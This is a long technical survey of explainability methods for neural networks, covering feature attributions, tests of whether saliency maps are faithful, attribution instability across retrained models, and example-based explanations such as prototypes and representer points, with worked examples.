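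This is right as a point about definitions, but it does not justify the inferences people draw. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. The theorem needs features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover rules that are either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose two rules have a combined effect of $x_1x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1$, where each variable is 1 if its rule is in force and 0 otherwise, and both are in force. Adding the first rule changes the effect by −½ if the second is absent and by +½ if it is present. The first rule's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0, although dropping the rule now would change the effect from ½ to 0.

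If an attribution method satisfies completeness, its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If each feature acts separately, a feature's score equals the change in output from returning that feature to its baseline. A nonzero score from integrated gradients, or from Shapley values that draw missing features independently, means that the network depends on the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input, provided the score is larger than the error in computing it. An auditor who finds such a score for race has evidence that the network uses race, but a score of zero isn't evidence that the network doesn't use it.

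Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) identified another difficulty with recourse. Near a decision boundary, the right advice can change abruptly between similar inputs, and a method whose scores vary smoothly with the input cannot capture that change.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near the current input, one draws $n$ random values for the feature from the neighbourhood and checks whether any of them changes the output. If the network ignores the feature there, the answer is always correct. If some value changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the slope never exceeds $L$, the test detects the dependence with a probability of at least

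$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

because every value within $\varepsilon/L$ of the one that matters also changes the output. For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and $L = 1$, each draw succeeds with probability 0.4, so five runs are enough for a detection rate of 92%. SHAP took far more in their experiments on tables, where 500 sets of features with 100 baseline examples each come to 50,000 runs per input.

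The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features must change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, because the chance that one draw succeeds shrinks exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how steep the network can be, which is hard to establish for a large network. With $L = 10$, even a single feature needs 57 runs for a 90% detection rate. Direct queries are therefore practical for a narrow question about a few features, but they can't search a whole image for unknown combinations.

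### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly compared the top five to ten features, and counted it as a disagreement if two methods chose different features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy weighed towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all of them thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

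Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the overlap between the top $k$ features of explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measures agreement between two attribution methods as the fraction of top-ranked features they share, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. The paper applies such measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models, and reports frequent disagreement in every kind of data and model. In a second study, 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did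 not know how to decide.

Much of this disagreement is expected because different methods measure different things, as the gradient and the Shapley values do for "either" at (1, 1). *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) adds the choice of baseline and data preparation as causes worth studying. In the lending example, a baseline of zero in the original income column gives income a score of +20. Shifting the column so that its mean is zero changes the score to −10, with the same applicant, model and baseline of zero.

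Agreement between methods does not establish what a score means either. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all fail to distinguish between the toy networks, so a person who uses all three still cannot tell how the output would respond to a change.

### Correlated features and retraining

Scores can also change when the method stays the same and the network is retrained. If two columns are near copies of each other, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first and another run a network that relies on the second, with equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, build a theorem on this. They consider a ranking of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and define three properties:

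- *Faithful*: the ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

No feature ranking can be complete, stable and consistent with every model's scores if retraining can reverse the order of two features. A complete ranking must place one of the two higher, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking contradicts any model that scores them the other way round. This result depends almost entirely on the premise that retraining can reverse the order, so the important question is how often that happens.

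Most of the experiments use boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained models, their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair reversed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, three correlated pairs kept a stable order because one feature in each was clearly more important.

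A smaller test on the tumour data used 20 small neural networks. The reversal rate exceeded 10% for 87% of feature pairs, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Random sampling in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since rerunning it on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable. But each retrained model also had a different split between training and test data, which may have inflated the figure for neural networks. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the split for boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

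Their remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. It trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie where the difference between two features is small compared with its variation. With $\bar{d}$ for the average difference, $s$ for its standard deviation and $M$ for the number of models, the test is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{d}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

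and a value below 1.96 counts as a tie. For perimeter and area, averages over 25 models still reversed 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there may have been just one such average to compute. Their own formula suggests that about 120 models would be needed to bring the rate down to 5%. That is affordable for small trees and out of reach for a large neural network.

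Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs also warn that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions. They therefore use the same list of concepts and the same stand-in for a missing word in every training run. This makes explanations comparable across runs, but the scores can still differ.

Whether instability is a fault depends on what one is trying to explain. A researcher who wants to know which measurements indicate cancer shouldn't rely on a ranking that changes with the random seed; it is better to treat those measurements as tied. A refused borrower wants to know about the model that made the decision. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 boosted-tree models, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on the model. Averaging the attributions over all 25 models gives every applicant a stable reason,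 but it may not be the reason the lender's actual model refused the loan.

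## Tests of whether heatmaps are faithful

Nobody knows how important each pixel of a photograph is to a trained classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew, we would not need to estimate it. A person can check a toy network by hand, but not one with millions of parameters. Researchers therefore choose a property that a faithful attribution should have and test whether heatmaps have it.

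Some tests require the heatmap to stay nearly the same after a tiny change to the input. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the network itself may react strongly to the change. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A faithful heatmap should change in such cases, so the test can penalise a heatmap method for a weakness of the network. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare heatmaps only between images that get nearly the same class score.

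### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains a network should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. They compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

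Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed both when layers were randomised and when labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a person could easily mistake one for a real explanation.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. For example, multiplying a three-pixel image, (0, 0.1, 1), pixel by pixel by two unrelated lists of slopes, (3, −2, 1) and (−1, 1, −2), gives the maps (0, −0.2, 1) and (0, 0.1, −2). The two maps rank the pixels identically by absolute size, because the image largely determines which products can be large, but in reverse order when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in Inception v3. After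 they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking by absolute size stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that barely change when a network's weights are randomised to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. A network with a single convolutional layer shows how the resemblance can arise. The slope at a pixel depends on which of the neurons covering the area around it are active. Across a uniform area the same neurons are active everywhere, so the slopes are equal, and they change only where the image does, whether the weights are trained or random.

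### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a heatmap method isn't necessarily at fault if it gives similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, there is nothing to highlight except the digit, so the correct maps for both networks may look alike. They therefore designed tasks where the correct maps must differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso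 more than the baboon for the trained network, but highlighted both for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score. A common way to compare two maps $A$ and $B$ is structural similarity, which multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for shared structure:

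$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps consist of unrelated random numbers, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.0009$, the term is about 0.009, compared with 1 for identical maps. By this test, the maps would appear almost perfectly sensitive to the weights, although neither depends on a network. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their results on the test.

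Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, with trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$. If $\phi$ ignores the surface of a lake, the whole network ignores it too, whatever $g$ computes. A faithful map must therefore be blank over the lake both before and after randomisation. They randomised the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that LRP maps kept much of their structure. In ResNet-34, where connections skip over layers, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should not have changed much either.

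The randomisation test can also contradict other tests. Binder and colleagues blurred patches of each image and compared the effect on the output with the heatmap. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation must depend on the network. If a method gives the same map for two networks that compute different things from the image, it cannot be explaining both. But the test does not justify ranking methods by how much their maps change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it more modestly, as one diagnostic among several. The paper randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 to check a new form of LRP, and cites Binder and colleagues' objections.

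### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the idea of comparing a network with a randomised one. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this mistake on 300 film reviews, using the language model BERT with random weights. Many components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at a threshold that about 5% of unrelated components would pass by chance.

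Correcting for multiple tests removes that error but leaves some false findings. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance, because even random layers pass on information about the words in the input. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. Suppose a heatmap method applied to a trained network puts an average of 60% of the importance on the dog across a set of photographs. If 30 of 99 randomised networks also reach 60% or more, the share including the trained network is 31 in 100, and the result is unremarkable. If only 2 do, the share is 3 in 100, which is much better evidence that training made the difference.

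Besides randomising all the weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers to learn what that block contributes, or use a partly trained copy of the network to see whether the finding appears early in training. These comparisons are easy to run because anyone with the network can make as many altered copies as they like.

The paper calls this kind of test a low bar. A heatmap can differ from chance and still not measure what people claim it does, and several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. The paper cites work in which researchers altered images so that the heatmap changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. Comparing the network with random ones would not reveal that problem.

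### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

If a heatmap is right about which pixels matter, deleting the highest-ranked ones should damage the output more than deleting others. The comparisons of AttnLRP with its rivals used a test of this kind. Kiourti and colleagues describe a version, usually called fidelity, that uses the scores themselves and not just their order. It takes many sets $S$ of features, replaces each set with baseline values $r$, and correlates the total score of the set with the fall in output:

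$$\text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to r})\Big)$$

In practice the sets all have the same size, and the result can depend on which size is chosen. If we add a third feature to the toy network "either", so that the output is $\text{either}(x_1, x_2) + 0.2x_3$, the Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible. Removing two at a time lowers it by 1 for the first two features and by 0.2 for each of the other pairs. The total scores of these pairs are 1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the same scores now give a correlation of +1, the best possible.

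Hooker and colleagues objected more generally that a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information. A method could do well on the deletion test by choosing pixels whose removal disrupts the network's output, whether or not they had mattered to the original decision.

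ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an attribution method by computing a heatmap for every training and test image, replacing the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, training five new networks from scratch, and measuring the loss of accuracy. The controls rank pixels at random or with an edge filter. On ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs, gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

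### A different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the deleted pixels were uninformative, because the remaining pixels may contain the same information. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by a watermark and a heatmap correctly marks it. With the watermark deleted, a new network will learn to recognise the dogs themselves, accuracy will barely fall, and the correct heatmap will get a poor score.

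ROAR also gives smooth maps an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that this was because its maps were smooth, and when they blurred their own maps, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the network can get a better ROAR score, and reports that simple processing that ignores the network often improves scores. One possible reason is that removing the pixels marked by a finely detailed map leaves a hole in the shape of the object, which a retrained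 network can learn to recognise, whereas using a blurred map removes the object and its outline together.

### Suppressor variables

Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to justify retraining. All 16 features contain a share of the same random noise, but only four also contain a trace of the signal that determines the label. They fitted a linear model and then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began deleting the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

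But the fitted model did depend on those 12 features. They contain the noise without the signal, so the model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. A retrained model doesn't need them, because the four informative features mix signal and noise in different proportions and can be combined to cancel the noise. Both results were correct, because the test without retraining measured which features the original model used and ROAR measured which features the task requires.

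A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model remove noise from other features. For example, suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $n$ is noise unrelated to $y$, and the features are $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The network $x_1 - x_2$ is always correct because subtracting the suppressor $x_2$ removes the noise. When $y = -1$ and $n = 2$, the input is (1, 2) and the output is −1. Setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output to 1, the wrong label.

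An attribution that gives $x_2$ no credit would therefore be unfaithful to the network, but a person who sees $x_2$ credited may wrongly conclude that it predicts the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, consider such credit a serious fault in attribution methods, and note that deletion tests reward methods for it. They give the example of a model that uses race or sex only to remove their influence from its predictions of reoffending, which may be desirable. A high score for race would correctly show that the model uses race, but an auditor couldn't tell from the score whether the model was discriminating or correcting for discrimination.

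### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can come closer to knowing which features a network uses by training it to rely on one they chose. They might insert a nonsense word into some film reviews and label every review that contains it positive. If the trained network then classifies even scathing reviews as positive when they contain the word, it must be using the word, and a good attribution method should rank the word at or near the top in importance.

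In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed such a protocol for text classifiers. They tested four classes of attribution method on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, using several datasets and types of planted cue. Some of the most popular configurations gave poor results even for simple cues. For BERT, a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well.

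Yona and Greenfeld's combined images work on the same principle, since the networks could reach high accuracy only by using the right object. In both cases, the correct explanation involves a cue that researchers made simple enough to control. A method that finds one inserted word may still fail on a network that combines hundreds of weak cues, and the BERT result may not carry over to other architectures. Planted cues in images also tend to be conspicuous, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous would pass the test.

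### Conspicuous or informative?

Clark and colleagues tested this last possibility directly. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had used LRP on a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The case became a prominent example of a heatmap exposing a shortcut, but nobody had checked whether LRP would also highlight the watermark in a network trained on data where it did not predict the class.

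Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. A pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each kind of data, using five random splits of the photographs and five sets of starting weights.

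The networks that had seen more watermarks on dogs used the watermarks to tell the classes apart. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the percentage of cat-and-dog pairs that a network puts in the right order, so guessing scores 50. The networks that had seen more watermarks on dogs scored 92.3 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 79.0 on images where half the cats and half the dogs had one. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 88–89 on every test set.

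They then put the watermark on every test image and computed heatmaps for versions with and without it. For each map, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark by the average for the whole image, ignoring signs. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice the average. The results for watermarked cats were:

| Method | Trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | Trained with watermarks on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
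|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same images scored between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark 1.79. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the training data had made the watermark informative or merely common explained 2–3%. This second effect was consistently in the expected direction, but it is far too small for someone looking at a single heatmap to tell a shortcut from a harmless mark.

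Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed almost as before. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark extra importance, but Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave it less importance than they gave the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training. This is consistent with a baseline of zero, because reversing the code moves pale pixels from far above the baseline to close to it.

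A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. One set of networks was trained on images in which half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles lighter. These networks relied heavily on brightness, and their score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel rose in bright images and fell in dark ones, whether or not brightness had been informative in training. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images, but only for the networks that had learned to use brightness.

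Clark and colleagues conclude that the tested methods respond mainly to what stands out in an image and largely independently of the network. The claim about what stands out is well supported for these methods at their default settings, but the claim of independence goes further than the data. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images and 84.7 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and the high scores in the last column may be partly faithful. The study doesn't report how much the watermark changed each network's output, which would have shown whether they are. Ignoring the signs of the heatmap values may also have hidden a difference between networks, because integrated gradients in Adebayo and colleagues' test changed in sign long before it changed in size. The experiments covered simple convolutional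 networks and left out Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion.

Either way, a bright watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence that the network has learned the shortcut of associating watermarks with a class. The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 on images with evenly spread watermarks, found without a heatmap, is strong evidence of it.

### What passing a test establishes

If a method passes the randomisation test, its maps depend on the trained weights. Noise also passes, so a pass justifies testing the method further but not yet trusting it.

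A method that does well on deletion without retraining has found pixels that change the network's output when one particular filler replaces them. That is enough for someone who wants to know the effect of that replacement. A method that does well on ROAR has found information that a new network of the same design could not recover from the rest of the image, which is evidence more about the data than about the original network.

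If a heatmap method ranks a planted cue first, this shows that it can find that type of cue in that type of network. The result is more convincing if the method also gives the cue a low score on the same images in a second network whose output does not depend on the cue. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, none of the five methods clearly separated networks that had learned the shortcut from those that had not.

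## Prototypes, criticisms and similar examples

A heatmap explains a prediction by highlighting parts of the input, but other examples can also explain it. For the spam filter that blocked a bank's letter, these could be a typical spam email, the training email most similar to the letter, or the training email that caused the mistake. To find the cause, influence functions estimate how the model would have turned out without a given email in its training data. Finding typical or similar emails only requires a measure of how similar two emails are.

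### Choosing prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a real example that stands for many others, and a criticism is a real example that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that people need both, because prototypes alone rarely convey how varied a dataset is. Their method, MMD-critic, starts from a similarity $k(x, x')$ that is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. It compares the $n$ examples $x_i$ with $m$ prototypes $z_j$ using a squared distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

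$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The first term is the same for every choice of prototypes. The second lowers the distance when the prototypes resemble many examples, and the third raises it when they resemble each other.

As an example, ten points fall into groups of 4, 4 and 2, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The first term is (16 + 16 + 4)/100 = 0.36. With one prototype, from a group of four, the squared distance is 0.36 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.56. With one prototype from each group of four, it is 0.36 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.06. In this simple case, the formula adds up the squared differences between each group's share of the data and its share of the prototypes.

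Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long for a real dataset, so MMD-critic is greedy. At each step it adds the example that leaves the smallest distance. For the ten points, this gives:

| Prototypes from the groups of 4, 4 and 2 | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.027 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.035 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 |

Adding a fourth prototype makes the match slightly worse, because one large group then has half the prototypes but only 40% of the data. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) avoids this problem by giving each prototype a weight. Three prototypes with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 match the ten points exactly.

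Kim and colleagues prove that the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, but only under very strict conditions. In a dataset of ten examples, no two different examples may have a similarity above 1/1177. With similarities that small, all sets of the same size score almost the same, so the choice hardly matters. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) asks what happens when the dataset is very large. For 1,000 examples, the limit is about one in a billion. The better argument for the greedy choice is that it works in practice. When Kim and colleagues classified handwritten digits by their nearest prototype, MMD-critic's prototypes did about as well as, or better than, those chosen by older methods.

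To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses a function that compares how densely the data and the prototypes cover a point $x$:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

With one prototype from each large group, $g$ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in the large groups and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 in the small one. The method favours large absolute values of $g$, so the first criticism comes from the small group. The other point in that group also has a value of 0.2, but choosing it would give two identical criticisms. To encourage variety, the method adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, which is minus infinity for two identical points. The second criticism has to come from a large group, which the prototypes slightly over-represent, so criticisms aren't necessarily rare cases.

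The criticisms for photographs of two dog breeds included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new image to one of six groups. Accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen images. Only four people took part and their results varied widely, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% is weak evidence that adding criticisms helped. The task also measured how well participants understood groups of images, not a network.

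### Pixels or hidden layers

MMD-critic does not require a neural network. For the handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues measured similarity between raw pixels, so the prototypes describe the data and would be the same for any classifier, including an untrained one. For the dogs, they compared photographs using the 2,048 numbers that a trained network had computed from each one. Those prototypes depend on which photographs the network represents similarly, so they can reveal something about the network.

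In the toy networks, the nearest neighbours of an input depend on the network when distance is measured in the hidden layer, but not when it is measured in pixel space. In pixel space, the input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and further from (0, 1), for either network. The hidden neuron of "either" has an activation of 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other three inputs, so (1, 0) has the same activation as (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden neuron of "both" has an activation of 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, so (1, 0) has the same activation as (0, 1) and (0, 0). Hidden-layer neighbours thus distinguish two networks that Shapley values and integrated gradients do not distinguish at (1, 1).

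To explain a prediction by nearest neighbours in a hidden layer, one runs the network on every training example and stores the activations $h(x)$ of a chosen layer, often the last before the output. One then runs it on the new input and lists the training examples with the smallest distance

$$\lVert h(x) - h(x^{(i)}) \rVert$$

A short distance shows that the network represents the two inputs similarly at that layer, but not that the shared part of the representation affects the output. For example, if the output weights are (1, 0), activations of (1, 0) and (1, 5) are far apart but give the same score, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) are closer but give different scores.

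### Representer points

A list of neighbours doesn't say how much each one supports the prediction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a class score into contributions from the training examples. Write the score as $f_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $w_c$ holds the output weights for class $c$. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large output weights, $\lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2$. Where training has converged, the slope with respect to $w_c$ is zero:

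$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_c(x^{(i)})}\, h(x^{(i)}) + 2\lambda w_c = 0$$

Solving for $w_c$ and multiplying by $h(x)$ gives

$$f_c(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i^c \; h(x^{(i)}) \cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_i^c = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_c(x^{(i)})}$$

Each training example's contribution is its dot-product similarity to the input times a weight. The contributions add up to the score, much as complete attributions add up over features. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

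A model with one hidden activation and one output is small enough to check by hand. Its two training examples have activations of 1 and 2 and correct answers of 5 and 2, and it is trained with squared error and $\lambda = ½$. The best output weight is 1.5, so the model outputs 1.5 and 3 on the two examples. Here each $\alpha$ is the correct answer minus the output, which gives 3.5 and −1. A new input with an activation of 2 gets an output of 3, the sum of $3.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 7$ from the first example and $-1 \times 2 \times 2 = -4$ from the second. The second example has the same activation as the new input but lowers the output, because its correct answer was below the model's output for it.

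For the many networks trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues train a new output layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. On a VGG-16 network this took less than a minute, and the copy's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The explanation then describes this copy, a very close surrogate for the original last layer. Because the copy learns from the original network's probabilities rather than the labels, the weights $\alpha$ now measure how far the copy's probabilities fall short of the original's on each training example.

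In one case Yeh and colleagues examined, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each contained antelopes but was labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside other large objects. This is plausible, and a person could easily have missed those images. Testing it would require correcting the labels, retraining the network and counting the errors again, but they only suggest cleaning the data. The four images could be similar to the misclassified ones without having caused the errors.

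On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method scored all training examples for one test image in 0.1 seconds, after a one-time preparation of 7 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds. The method is faster because it treats everything below the last layer as fixed, so it can't show how a training example shaped the hidden representation.

### Which similarity measures behave sensibly

Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, is an alternative to distance. One can also compare parameter gradients instead of activations, so that two examples count as similar if learning from them would change the network in similar ways. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set three minimal tests for such measures:

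- *Randomisation*: the ranking of training examples by similarity should change when random weights replace the trained ones, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test for heatmaps.
- *Same class*: the most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts. "This is a cat because it resembles this dog" is a poor explanation.
- *Same subclass*: Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained on those. The most similar example should still share the input's original class, so that a cat is explained by a cat and not by a frog that happens to be in the same large class.

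They used two datasets each of images, texts and tables. The scores below are the average share of test inputs that passed:

| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
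| Dot product in the last hidden layer | failed | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
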